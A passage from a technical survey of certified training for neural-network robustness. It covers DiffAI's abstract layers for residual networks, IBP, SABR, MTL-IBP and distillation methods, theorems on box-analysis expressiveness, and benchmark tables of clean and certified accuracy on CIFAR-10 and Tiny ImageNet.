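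Timeouts make up 30 per cent of the benchmark instead of 5 per cent. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of the 60 selected instances, compared with 95 per cent of the full test sets. PyRAT solved 27 per cent, and SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

The results on the full test sets also show how much undecided inputs can affect certified accuracy. On three of the six networks, fewer than 3 per cent of the properties timed out. On the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255, 14.33 per cent timed out, so the share of images it classifies correctly and robustly could be up to 14.33 percentage points higher than the share α,β-CROWN proved.

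## Training residual networks with abstract layers

With ordinary training, a residual network has an adversarial example in almost every input ball of a radius such as 8/255, so even a better analysis cannot certify its classifications there. On smaller balls the classification may be robust, but the bounds are often too loose to prove it. Certified training addresses both problems by including the bounds in the training loss. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, first released in 2019, Mirman, Singh and Vechev used it to train networks as deep as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

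### Why ordinary training leaves loose bounds

Ordinary training uses only the scores on the training images, so it does not discourage large positive and negative weights whose effects cancel, and boxes cannot represent this cancellation.

For example, a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels computes each output from 576 weighted inputs. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, the convolution multiplies a uniform box radius by 28.8. An unstable ReLU with a symmetric input range halves the radius, so each layer multiplies it by about 14. In a chain of these layers without skip connections, a radius of 1 would exceed 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, after 34 layers.

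Training against attacks makes a network more robust but does not directly control its bounds. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), which presents a method for generating abstract transformers automatically, tests small convolutional networks trained in different ways. On CIFAR-10, the analysis proved 96 per cent of the properties for a network with certified training and 1 per cent for one trained against attacks, at the same radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.005, it proved 100 per cent with certified training, 94 per cent with training against attacks and 90 per cent with ordinary training. The training method therefore matters most when the ball is large enough to make the bounds loose.

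### Turning bounds into a loss

DiffAI, the training system that Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs an abstract interpretation at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve the resulting bounds. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), summed over all rival classes j.

We obtain a loss for the whole ball by replacing each margin mⱼ in L with its lower bound on the ball. L decreases as any margin increases, so the new loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss at every point of the ball. If the new loss is below log 2, about 0.693, it proves robustness, because any lower bound of zero or less would add at least 1 to the sum in L.

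The first version of DiffAI used a hinge loss, which penalizes the bound on a margin only while that bound is below a threshold. Gowal and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with cross-entropy. *DiffAI v3*, the later software's documentation from the SRI lab at ETH Zurich, lists cross-entropy as the new default.

The rules for boxes and zonotopes consist of additions, multiplications, absolute values and a few case distinctions, so PyTorch can differentiate the bounds with respect to the weights.

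Example A shows the effect of one training step. Let a trainable weight w multiply both ReLUs, so that c = w·(ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)), and let the correct class have the fixed score 3.5. The box analysis gives a lower bound of 3.5 − 4w on the margin. At w = 1 this bound is −0.5, the loss is 0.97, and its derivative with respect to w is 2.49. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers w to 0.75, which reduces the loss to 0.48 and raises the bound to 0.5, so the box analysis now proves the property for which it returned "unknown" before the step.

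The true margin was at least 1.5 before the step, so the classification was already robust. The step made the proof easier by reducing the largest value of c from 2 to 1.5. If the network needs large values of c to classify other images correctly, this change lowers its accuracy.

### Correlation and decorrelation layers

Hybrid zonotopes give each neuron v a private error B_v and shared error coefficients E_vj, which makes them a compromise between boxes and zonotopes. Mirman, Singh and Vechev let a network's designer set this compromise separately for each part of the network by inserting abstract layers.

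An abstract layer returns every actual value unchanged, so it does not affect the network's scores. It changes only the abstract element that passes through it. Because the actual values stay the same, this change is sound if the new element contains the old one.

A correlation layer turns private errors into shared ones. For each selected neuron v, it adds a noise symbol η_new that no other neuron uses yet and sets

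E′_v,new = B_v and B′_v = 0.

The element still represents exactly the same set of values. The benefit comes later, when several neurons receive the new symbol and its contributions can cancel.

A decorrelation layer does the reverse. For a selected set J of shared symbols, it deletes their coefficients and sets

B′_v = B_v + Σ |E_vj|, summed over j in J,

for every neuron v. Each neuron keeps its range, but the element loses the dependence that the deleted symbols recorded. The new set contains the old one and may be larger.

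A residual block with branch F(x) = −½x outputs x − ½x = ½x, so its output has a radius of 0.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. If x has only a private error of 1, the skip path contributes an error of 1 and the branch an error of ½. These errors cannot cancel, so the computed radius is 1.5. With a correlation layer before the block, x becomes η₁ and the output becomes η₁ − ½η₁ = ½η₁, which has the correct radius.

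The choice of symbols matters for decorrelation. Suppose two neurons are

u = 1 + η₁ + 0.1η₂ and v = 1 − η₁ + 0.1η₂.

The sum u + v is 2 + 0.2η₂, with radius 0.2. Removing η₂ leaves this radius unchanged and increases the radius of u − v only from 2 to 2.2. Removing η₁ would increase the radius of the sum from 0.2 to 2.2.

The layers therefore differ in how they select neurons or symbols:

- CorrelateAll converts every private error.
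- CorrelateMax converts the k largest private errors.
- CorrelateFixed converts the errors of k neurons at fixed, evenly spaced positions.
- DecorrelateMin removes the symbols with the smallest total coefficients and keeps k of them.
- DecorrelateAll removes all shared symbols, which leaves a box.

For ResNet-Tiny, a wide residual network with 12 layers, the FewCombo arrangement first gives shared symbols to 32 of the 3,072 pixel values. It keeps eight symbols after the first convolution, four after the first residual block and none after the second, then creates ten new ones before the fully connected layers. The early layers thus keep some dependence between neurons, and boxes represent the remaining uncertainty.

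These layers operate only during training, except for a CorrelateAll layer that comes before the last affine layer and also operates during verification. This layer prevents any loss of precision in the last affine layer, as merging the subtraction of scores into that affine layer does for boxes. Since the final verification does not use the other abstract layers, any improvement from them must come from better weights.

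### DeepLoss

If the bounds overflow before the output, a loss computed there gives no useful gradient. DeepLoss is an abstract layer that adds a loss computed from the bounds at an intermediate point, where they are still finite. Training can then reduce the errors in the early layers until the output bounds become usable.

The additional loss is temporary, so the final epochs (passes through the training images) optimize only the losses at the output. In SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, the weight of this loss stays at 0 for 40 epochs, rises to 0.2 over the next 50, and then returns to 0. ResNet-Large, a wider network with 66 million parameters, has two DeepLoss layers. The loss weight for the first starts at 0, jumps to 0.5 after one epoch, and later declines to 0 over 50 epochs. The loss weight for the second rises gradually to 0.1 before it also declines.

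### A language for training goals

Certified training often fails if it uses the full ball from the start. The designer has to decide which part of the ball to use, how much weight to give its loss, and how both should change over time. Mirman, Singh and Vechev built a small language for these decisions. Its main expressions are:

- Point trains on the image itself with the ordinary loss.
- Box trains on the loss for a whole box, computed from its bounds.
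- Sub(δ, g) applies the goal g to a smaller ball, with δ times the original radius.
- Mix(g₁, g₂, λ) adds the losses of two goals with weights 1 − λ and λ.
- Sample chooses a point inside the ball and trains on a smaller box around it.
- Lin(s, e, t, i) is a schedule, which keeps the value s for i epochs and then moves evenly to e over t epochs.

The scheme for ResNet-34 combines all of them. With the schedules δ = Lin(0, 1, 200, 40) and λ = Lin(0, 0.5, 200, 40), it is

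Mix(Point, Sub(δ, Sample(δ, 1, Uniform, Box)), λ).

The network trains on ordinary images for the first 40 epochs. Over the next 200 epochs, three quantities rise together: the radius of the ball, the size of the sampled box relative to that ball, and the weight of the box loss. From epoch 240 on, the box is the full ball of radius 8/255, and its loss and the ordinary loss each have a weight of one half.

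Halfway through the rise, at epoch 140, the ball has radius 4/255 and the box has half that radius, 2/255. The program picks the centre of the box at random, moving each pixel by at most 2/255, so the box fits inside the ball. The loss is then three quarters of the ordinary loss plus one quarter of the box loss.

Small boxes produce finite, informative bounds even early in training, and random centres make the training cover different parts of the ball. Without Sample, the box stays centred on the image and grows. Mirman, Singh and Vechev use this simpler scheme as their baseline because it expresses the training method of Gowal and colleagues.

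The language can also include attacks. The IFGSM goal searches for an adversarial example in a few gradient steps and trains on the point it finds. The BiSample goal uses an attack to build a box in which each pixel may move, in either direction, as far as the attack moved it. The box is therefore widest at the pixels that the attack changed most. ResNet-Large uses BiSample.

### Abstract layers on ResNet-Tiny

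All the main experiments used CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Mirman, Singh and Vechev measured accuracy and verified share on all 10,000 test images, so the verified share is a certified accuracy. They also ran a 20-step attack. A network that always returns the same class would have 10 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent certified accuracy.

The most direct test of abstract layers compares three arrangements of them in ResNet-Tiny, each trained for 350 epochs with the same scheme. ManyFixed has more abstract layers and keeps more shared symbols than FewCombo.

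| Extra abstract layers | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 21.4% | 29.4% | 130 |
| FewCombo | 19.6% | 21.9% | 29.0% | 220 |
| ManyFixed | 19.2% | 21.4% | 28.9% | 345 |

FewCombo raised certified accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and lengthened each epoch by 69 per cent. ManyFixed took much longer still and did slightly worse on every measure. Mirman, Singh and Vechev suspect that its fixed correlation layers interfere with the decorrelation layers directly after them. Private errors tend to accumulate while shared ones shrink, so a rule that keeps the largest symbols may favour those the fixed layer has just created.

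The gain is less certain than this table suggests. In another experiment, they trained the same network for 400 epochs with four schemes, each with and without FewCombo. With FewCombo, certified accuracy was 1.0 to 1.5 points higher for three of the schemes, but for the baseline it fell from 19.6 to 19.2 per cent. The baseline without any extra layers matched the best result in the table above. The tables give one result per configuration, so they don't show how much of these differences comes from random variation between training runs.

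The network without extra layers still classified 21.4 per cent of the images correctly under attack, so at most that share can be both correctly classified and robust. Its certified accuracy is 17.7 per cent, which a verifier with tighter bounds could therefore raise by at most 3.7 points. The network misclassifies most of the uncertified images even without an attack.

### SkipNet-18

Mirman, Singh and Vechev failed to train SkipNet-18 with the baseline scheme. They stopped the run after 350 epochs, when the network's accuracy was 10.2 per cent, about the level of guessing. Sampling smaller boxes solved the problem.

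| Training of SkipNet-18 | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 152 | 10.2% | – |
| Sampled boxes | 102 | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| Sampled boxes and attacks | 260 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| Sampled boxes, abstract layers and DeepLoss | 342 | 29.5% | 18.5% |

Abstract layers and DeepLoss increased accuracy by one point but reduced certified accuracy by two, and each epoch took more than three times as long. For this network, the choice of boxes mattered far more than the precision of the analysis.

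Anyone repeating the failed run should use the paper's definition of it, because the scheme ETH SRI lists under this baseline's name already includes sampling.

### Deeper networks and the short-path hypothesis

The next table gives the best certified result for each residual network and the smallest number of affine layers on any path from input to output, not counting average pooling. The layer counts are based on the layer lists in the paper's appendix. An identity skip adds no affine layers to a path, and a projection shortcut adds one.

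| Network | Neurons | Shortest path | Extra abstract layers | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 8 | Yes | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 17 | No | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 7 | No | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 10 | Yes | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 7 | No | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 4 | No | 36.4% | 21.9% |

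ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 needed no abstract layers beyond the CorrelateAll before the last layer. Mirman, Singh and Vechev suggest that a network like these first learns to classify through its short paths, which form a small network that is easier to make provably robust. It could then start to use the longer paths where they don't loosen the bounds too much.

The path lengths partly fit this idea. The baseline diverged on SkipNet-18, where every path passes through at least 17 affine layers, while the deeper networks have paths through seven or fewer. But SkipNet-18 trained successfully without extra abstract layers once the scheme sampled smaller boxes, and the schemes for the deeper networks all included sampling. The paper reports only one scheme for each of them, so we can't tell whether short paths or sampling made the difference.

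The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis. One could test it by removing the branches from a ResNet-34 at different stages of training and measuring the accuracy of the short network that remains. If the hypothesis is right, this short network should account for most of the full network's accuracy early in training.

ResNet-Large is the clearest failure among the completed runs, with a certified accuracy of only 3.0 per cent despite having both abstract layers and two DeepLoss layers. Training stopped after 100 epochs because each one took almost nine minutes, so longer training might have improved the result. Mirman, Singh and Vechev call it the deepest provably robust network by shortest path, but their SkipNet-18 is deeper by that measure.

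### What the depth gained

The experiments showed that certified training can work on networks with up to 4.5 million neurons. They did not show that this size improves certified accuracy. The paper's appendix also contains results for much smaller networks without skip connections, at the same radius:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 500 | 33.5% | 19.0% |
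| Small convolutional | 4,852 | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Large convolutional | 229,576 | 46.2% | 27.2% |

The small convolutional network had a higher certified accuracy than every residual network in the paper, though it has less than a hundredth as many neurons as ResNet-18. The fully connected network with 500 neurons had a certified accuracy within half a percentage point of ResNet-34's. Differences in the training schemes may explain part of this, but the extra depth gave no advantage in these results.

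At a radius of 3/255, the large convolutional network had an accuracy of 61.1 per cent and a certified accuracy of 44.5 per cent. The low figures at 8/255 are therefore due to the size of the ball as well as the training method.

### What later work kept

Later researchers used the trained networks more than the abstract layers. The networks became standard tests for verifiers because their bounds are tight enough for a proof at 8/255. Müller and colleagues, for example, used them to test GPUPoly.

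*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used three of the same networks to test BBPoly, a variant of DeepPoly that runs on an ordinary processor. It reports that DeepPoly needed about 41 hours for one image on ResNet-18. BBPoly took about 16 minutes per image on average because it summarizes several layers at a time with linear bounds. ResNet-34 classified 39 of the first 100 test images correctly, and BBPoly proved 22 of these robust.

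A simpler training method soon gave better results on plain convolutional networks. Müller and colleagues also ran GPUPoly on two such networks for CIFAR-10, each with about 230,000 neurons, at the same radius of 8/255. GPUPoly proved robustness for 28.4 per cent of all test images on the network trained with DiffAI, and for 33.0 per cent on the one trained with CROWN-IBP, which needs no hybrid zonotopes or abstract layers. The two networks were almost equally accurate, but they may differ in other training settings, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the bounds alone.

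## Certified training today and its cost in accuracy

Certified training now relies mostly on boxes, the loosest bounds available, and often combines them with attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best ReLU networks at a radius of 2/255 have a certified accuracy of about 65 per cent and a clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images they classify correctly, of about 79 per cent. At 8/255, these figures fall to about 36 and 54 per cent. Networks trained only against attacks have a clean accuracy of about 88 per cent at the smaller radius and 78 per cent at the larger, but verifiers can certify almost none of their classifications. Nearly all the leading results come from a seven-layer convolutional network without skip connections.

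### Training with IBP

Like DiffAI, the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues puts lower bounds on the margins into the cross-entropy loss. Call the result the certified loss L_cert, and call the ordinary loss on the image itself the clean loss L_clean. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the combined loss as

κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_cert.

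Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train for a few warm-up epochs on the clean loss alone.
2. Start the ramp-up with radius 0 and κ = 1.
3. For each batch of images, run the box analysis on balls of the current radius and compute L_cert from the bounds on the margins.
4. Update the weights with the gradient of the combined loss, then raise the radius and lower κ slightly.
5. When the radius reaches its final value and κ reaches 0 (or another chosen end value), keep both fixed for the remaining epochs.

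Example A shows why training starts with a small radius. If both inputs lie within r of 0, boxes bound c by 4r, so the margin against the fixed score 3.5 is at least 3.5 − 4r. The certified loss is 0.08 at r = 0.25, close to the clean loss of 0.03, but it is 0.97 at r = 1. The network can therefore learn the classes while the two losses are still similar, and tighten its bounds later.

Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs to keep training stable. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with a new initialization, batch normalization and a penalty on wide bounds.

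The initialization matters because ordinary starting weights can make the box radius grow at every layer. If a convolution has 576 weighted inputs per output and the unstable ReLUs after it halve the radius, the radius stays constant only when the average absolute weight is 2/576, or about 0.0035. Shi and colleagues draw the initial weights from a Gaussian with a variance small enough to prevent this growth.

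Training on box bounds also tends to switch neurons off, because an inactive ReLU outputs exactly 0 and adds nothing to the width of the box. A network with too many inactive ReLUs has few neurons left to distinguish the classes. Batch normalization before each ReLU centres the ReLU's inputs, which makes the numbers of active and inactive neurons more balanced.

### SABR and MTL-IBP

Let L_worst be the highest loss at any point of the ball. An attack finds one point in the ball, whose loss L_adv cannot exceed L_worst. The certified loss cannot be lower than L_worst, so

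L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_cert.

Training on L_adv gives accurate networks that verifiers can rarely certify, while training on L_cert gives certifiable networks with low clean accuracy. Newer methods use a loss between the two.

SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the box analysis on only part of the ball. An attack finds a point with a high loss. SABR then moves this point inwards if necessary, so that a small box of radius λε around it fits inside the ball, and computes the certified loss on that box. DiffAI also trained on smaller boxes but placed them at random. With λ = 1 SABR is IBP, and with λ = 0 it trains only on the point the attack finds.

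The 2024 method MTL-IBP computes both losses and mixes them:

L = α·L_cert + (1 − α)·L_adv.

This α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slope of a linear bound. CC-IBP, a similar method, mixes the margins instead and computes one loss from the result. The best weight depends strongly on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Even with a weight of 0.004, the certified loss can influence training because it is often much larger than the adversarial loss.

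Neither the SABR loss nor the MTL-IBP loss is a sound upper bound on L_worst, so both can be low for a ball that contains an adversarial example. In Example A, let c be the score of a rival class and let the correct class have a fixed score of 1.5. The classification is not robust, because the margin is −0.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. An attack that starts at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.1, where the gradient is zero, stays there. SABR with λ = 0.2 then analyses a box on which both ReLUs are inactive, finds a margin of 1.5 and computes a loss of 0.20. MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 computes 0.23. L_worst is 0.97, and any loss above log 2, or 0.69, means a wrong classification.

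The final certificates are still sound because they don't depend on the training loss. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds the margins of the trained network on the whole ball. A misleading training loss can, however, produce a network that is hard to certify.

### Why loose bounds often train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds make worse training losses, even though they are closer to L_worst. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and then certified each network with the bounds used in training. In the table, tightness is the area under the curve of certified share against radius for an MNIST network with ordinary training, so higher values mean tighter bounds.

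| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Low |
| A form of hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | High |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | High |

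A perfect optimizer would do at least as well with strictly tighter bounds, because the tighter analysis certifies every network that the looser one does. The hybrid zonotopes in the table are strictly tighter than boxes, yet training with them gave worse results. Jovanović and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in gradient descent, and proposed two properties that make a loss hard to minimize.

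The first is discontinuity. Take a neuron ReLU(x + w) with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable bias w. For w slightly below 0, CROWN's area rule gives the lower line slope 0, and the lower bound on the neuron is 0. For w slightly above 0, the rule gives it slope 1, and the bound drops to about −1. A tiny change in w can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient on one side of 0 does not reflect that jump.

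The hybrid zonotopes have a similar problem because they replace an unstable ReLU's output with an interval that does not depend on the input. If the network subtracts ReLU(x + w) from an identical copy, the difference is always 0. As w approaches 1 from below, the lower bound on this difference approaches −2, but at w = 1 the ReLUs become stable, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Boxes and DeepZ have no such jumps. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches 0 and to 0 as u approaches 0, so the band continuously approaches the rule for stable ReLUs.

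Sensitivity is how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights by δ times a fixed direction, every box bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at each unstable ReLU, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ. For a network with three affine layers of M neurons and two ReLU layers, these polynomials have degree at most 6M², or 60,000 when M = 100. Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

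Five kinds of bounds are too few to separate these effects, and the pattern has one exception, a fully connected FashionMNIST network on which CROWN-IBP outperformed boxes by 41.1 to 40.4 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effects more directly by widening ordinary boxes before each ReLU. In one version, they widened the boxes by a constant 1.5 at both ends. In the others, the extra width varied between 0 and 1.5 and jumped as the bounds changed, so these boxes were tighter. On MNIST, the constant version certified 77.3 per cent of the images. The version with the fewest jumps certified 79.6 per cent, and the one with the most jumps certified 11.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. Discontinuity alone can therefore ruin training, although a small amount of it did less harm than the extra width.

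These experiments used large radii. At smaller radii, tighter bounds can help if training introduces them carefully. Kaulen and colleagues tuned a version of CROWN-IBP that gradually changes the mixture of linear and box bounds in its loss. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best settings used almost only box bounds by the end of training. Keeping a substantial share of linear bounds to the end worked better at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94 per cent, compared with 55.99 per cent for IBP.

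In 2025, Balauca and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and makes training with tight bounds possible. The highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks still come from methods that use boxes.

### What networks with tight box bounds can represent

Baader, Mirman and Vechev published a theorem in 2020 showing that any continuous real-valued function f on a closed and bounded set can be approximated by a ReLU network whose box analysis is almost exact. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates f to within δ and for which, on every input box inside the set, the computed interval extends at most δ beyond the true range of f on that box. The theorem excludes the simplest version of one possible explanation for low accuracy under box training, namely that few useful functions have a network on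 which boxes are precise.

The absolute value shows how such a network can work. The obvious network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, boxes bound each term by 0.5 and the sum by 1, twice the true maximum. Now cut the function into ten horizontal slices. For k from 0 to 9, let

gₖ(x) = min(1, ReLU(10x − k) + ReLU(−10x − k)).

For x between −1 and 1, |x| equals one tenth of the sum of all ten slices. Computing the minimum takes one more ReLU, since min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), and box analysis adds no error in this step. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, box analysis overestimates the sum of the two ReLUs in the first five slices, but the minimum caps each of these slices at 1. The other five are 0, so the upper bound is exactly 0.5. On other intervals the bound can be too high by at most 0.05, and using more slices reduces this error. The general proof also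 cuts f into slices and builds each slice from many small bumps.

Exact box bounds on every interval are impossible, however, even for |x|. To see this, take any ReLU network that computes |x|, and a short interval from −s to t around 0. For each neuron, let U(s, t) be the distance from its value at x = 0 up to its box upper bound, and D(s, t) the distance down to its lower bound. For the input itself, U = t and D = s. Both distances are sums of a part that depends only on s and a part that depends only on t, and every layer preserves this property:

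- An affine layer adds the distances of its inputs with non-negative weights.
- A ReLU whose input is positive at x = 0 stays active on a short enough interval and changes neither distance. If the input is negative at x = 0, both distances become 0.
- A ReLU whose input is exactly 0 at x = 0 keeps U and sets D to 0.

Therefore, at the output, U(r, r) = U(r, 0) + U(0, r). Since |x| reaches r on each half of the interval from −r to r, both terms must be at least r for the bound to be sound. The upper bound on the whole interval is therefore at least 2r, twice the true maximum. Skip connections don't avoid this, because the addition they perform is affine.

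The two results are compatible because the approximation theorem fixes the tolerance before it chooses the network, and the other result rules out only a network whose box analysis is exact at every scale. The network with ten slices also doubles the bound on very short intervals. Between −0.02 and 0.02 it gives 0.04 instead of 0.02, an error within the tolerance.

In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for every network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification over these points that box analysis cannot prove. This specification depends on the network. If the specification is fixed first, with some distance between the regions of different classes, the approximation theorem still gives a network that box analysis can certify.

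The same authors proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For every radius below 1, there is a finite set of points at least 2 apart that no such network can classify with box certificates on the balls of that radius around them, even though the balls are disjoint. Box certificates therefore require some depth. The approximation theorem does not restrict the number of layers, and the slices above need two hidden layers.

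In 2024, Baader and colleagues studied whether tighter relaxations avoid these limits. They found that tighter relaxations can be exact on networks for a larger class of piecewise linear functions of one input. But for some convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions of several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is not exact on any network.

None of these theorems explains the accuracies of trained networks. The approximation theorem gives no useful bound on the network's size and does not show that gradient descent can find the network. The impossibility results do not rule out networks that are precise enough for a given radius.

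### Certified accuracies in 2026

Papers on certified training usually report one network per method, though each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Comparing single networks can therefore favour whichever method was tuned to a convenient trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on a method's front if no other configuration of that method is at least as good in both accuracies and higher in at least one.

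For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 configurations each, varying the learning rate, the schedules, the attack strength and the method's own weights. They ranked the configurations using quick incomplete analyses, then verified the best ones using α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives one configuration from each front, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it.

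| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Earlier papers had tuned several methods poorly. In a 2025 benchmark, CROWN-IBP reached a clean accuracy of 67.60 per cent and a certified accuracy of 57.11 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The new search raised these figures by almost nine and almost four percentage points, respectively. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual transition from clean to certified loss, which proved important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained almost four points of clean accuracy and three of certified accuracy over the same benchmark's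 results.

At 8/255, the newer methods improve on the older ones much less than their original papers suggested. No later method in the table has higher certified accuracy than IBP, which dates from 2018. SABR and MTL-IBP add three to four points of clean accuracy, and all four methods contribute configurations to the joint Pareto front. At the smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are better than the two older methods on both measures. SABR tends to give the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy.

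All these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set. At 2/255, every front tuned on the validation set was worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They also found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across repeated training runs, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

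Verification accounts for much of the computing time. Verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and did not change the final fronts.

### Learning from a network trained against attacks

A network trained against attacks is more accurate than a certifiable one, so it can serve as the teacher in knowledge distillation. The certifiable network, the student, learns to imitate the teacher while the certified part of the loss keeps the student's bounds tight.

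De Palma applies distillation to the features, the activations before the last affine layer. His method, CC-Dist, adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty on the squared distance between the student's features on the ball and the teacher's features on the original image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one percentage point but did not clearly improve certified accuracy.

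The teacher must be robust to attacks. With a teacher from ordinary training, the student's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.52 per cent, lower than with no teacher. But the teacher need not be certifiable. On the first 500 test images, the verifier could certify 1.2 per cent for the teacher trained against attacks and 64.4 per cent for its student.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

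(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·L_cert.

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is 0 when they agree. In AD-CERT it replaces the adversarial loss of MTL-IBP, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The distillation term is instead lowest at a finite student margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.05, this margin against the rival is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9.

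| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in both CIFAR-10 columns, by little more than half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, the well-tuned MTL-IBP network has clearly higher certified accuracy without a teacher. CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy on all three benchmarks. The gains from distillation are therefore no larger than those from careful tuning. Nobody has yet compared the Pareto fronts of the distillation methods.

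Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beat CC-Dist by 5.40 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 when both used the same teacher and settings. But the settings were AD-CERT's, and CC-Dist reached only 59.80 per cent with them, almost five points below De Palma's own result. AD-CERT's advantage over a well-tuned CC-Dist is probably much smaller.

The AD-CERT networks also show where certified training loses accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy is 73.55 per cent for the teacher and 53.69 per cent for the student. The student correctly classifies 36.69 per cent of the test images under AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, and α,β-CROWN certifies 35.84 per cent. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.85 points to this network's certified accuracy, whereas training for certifiability lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 points. At 2/255, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack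 and certified accuracy is 3.31 points.

Other architectures can do better at the large radius. SortNet, a network built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input, has a clean accuracy of 54.84 per cent and a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But at 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.94 per cent, well below that of the best ReLU networks.

### Depth and skip connections

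Every ReLU network in the two tables above is a CNN7, a plain convolutional network with seven layers and batch normalization. Kaulen and colleagues also tried five and nine layers and different widths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide seven-layer network gave the strongest results overall, and the other configurations they list on the joint fronts have five or seven layers. The comparison gives no sign that using more than seven layers helps, though its shorter time limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured smaller networks.

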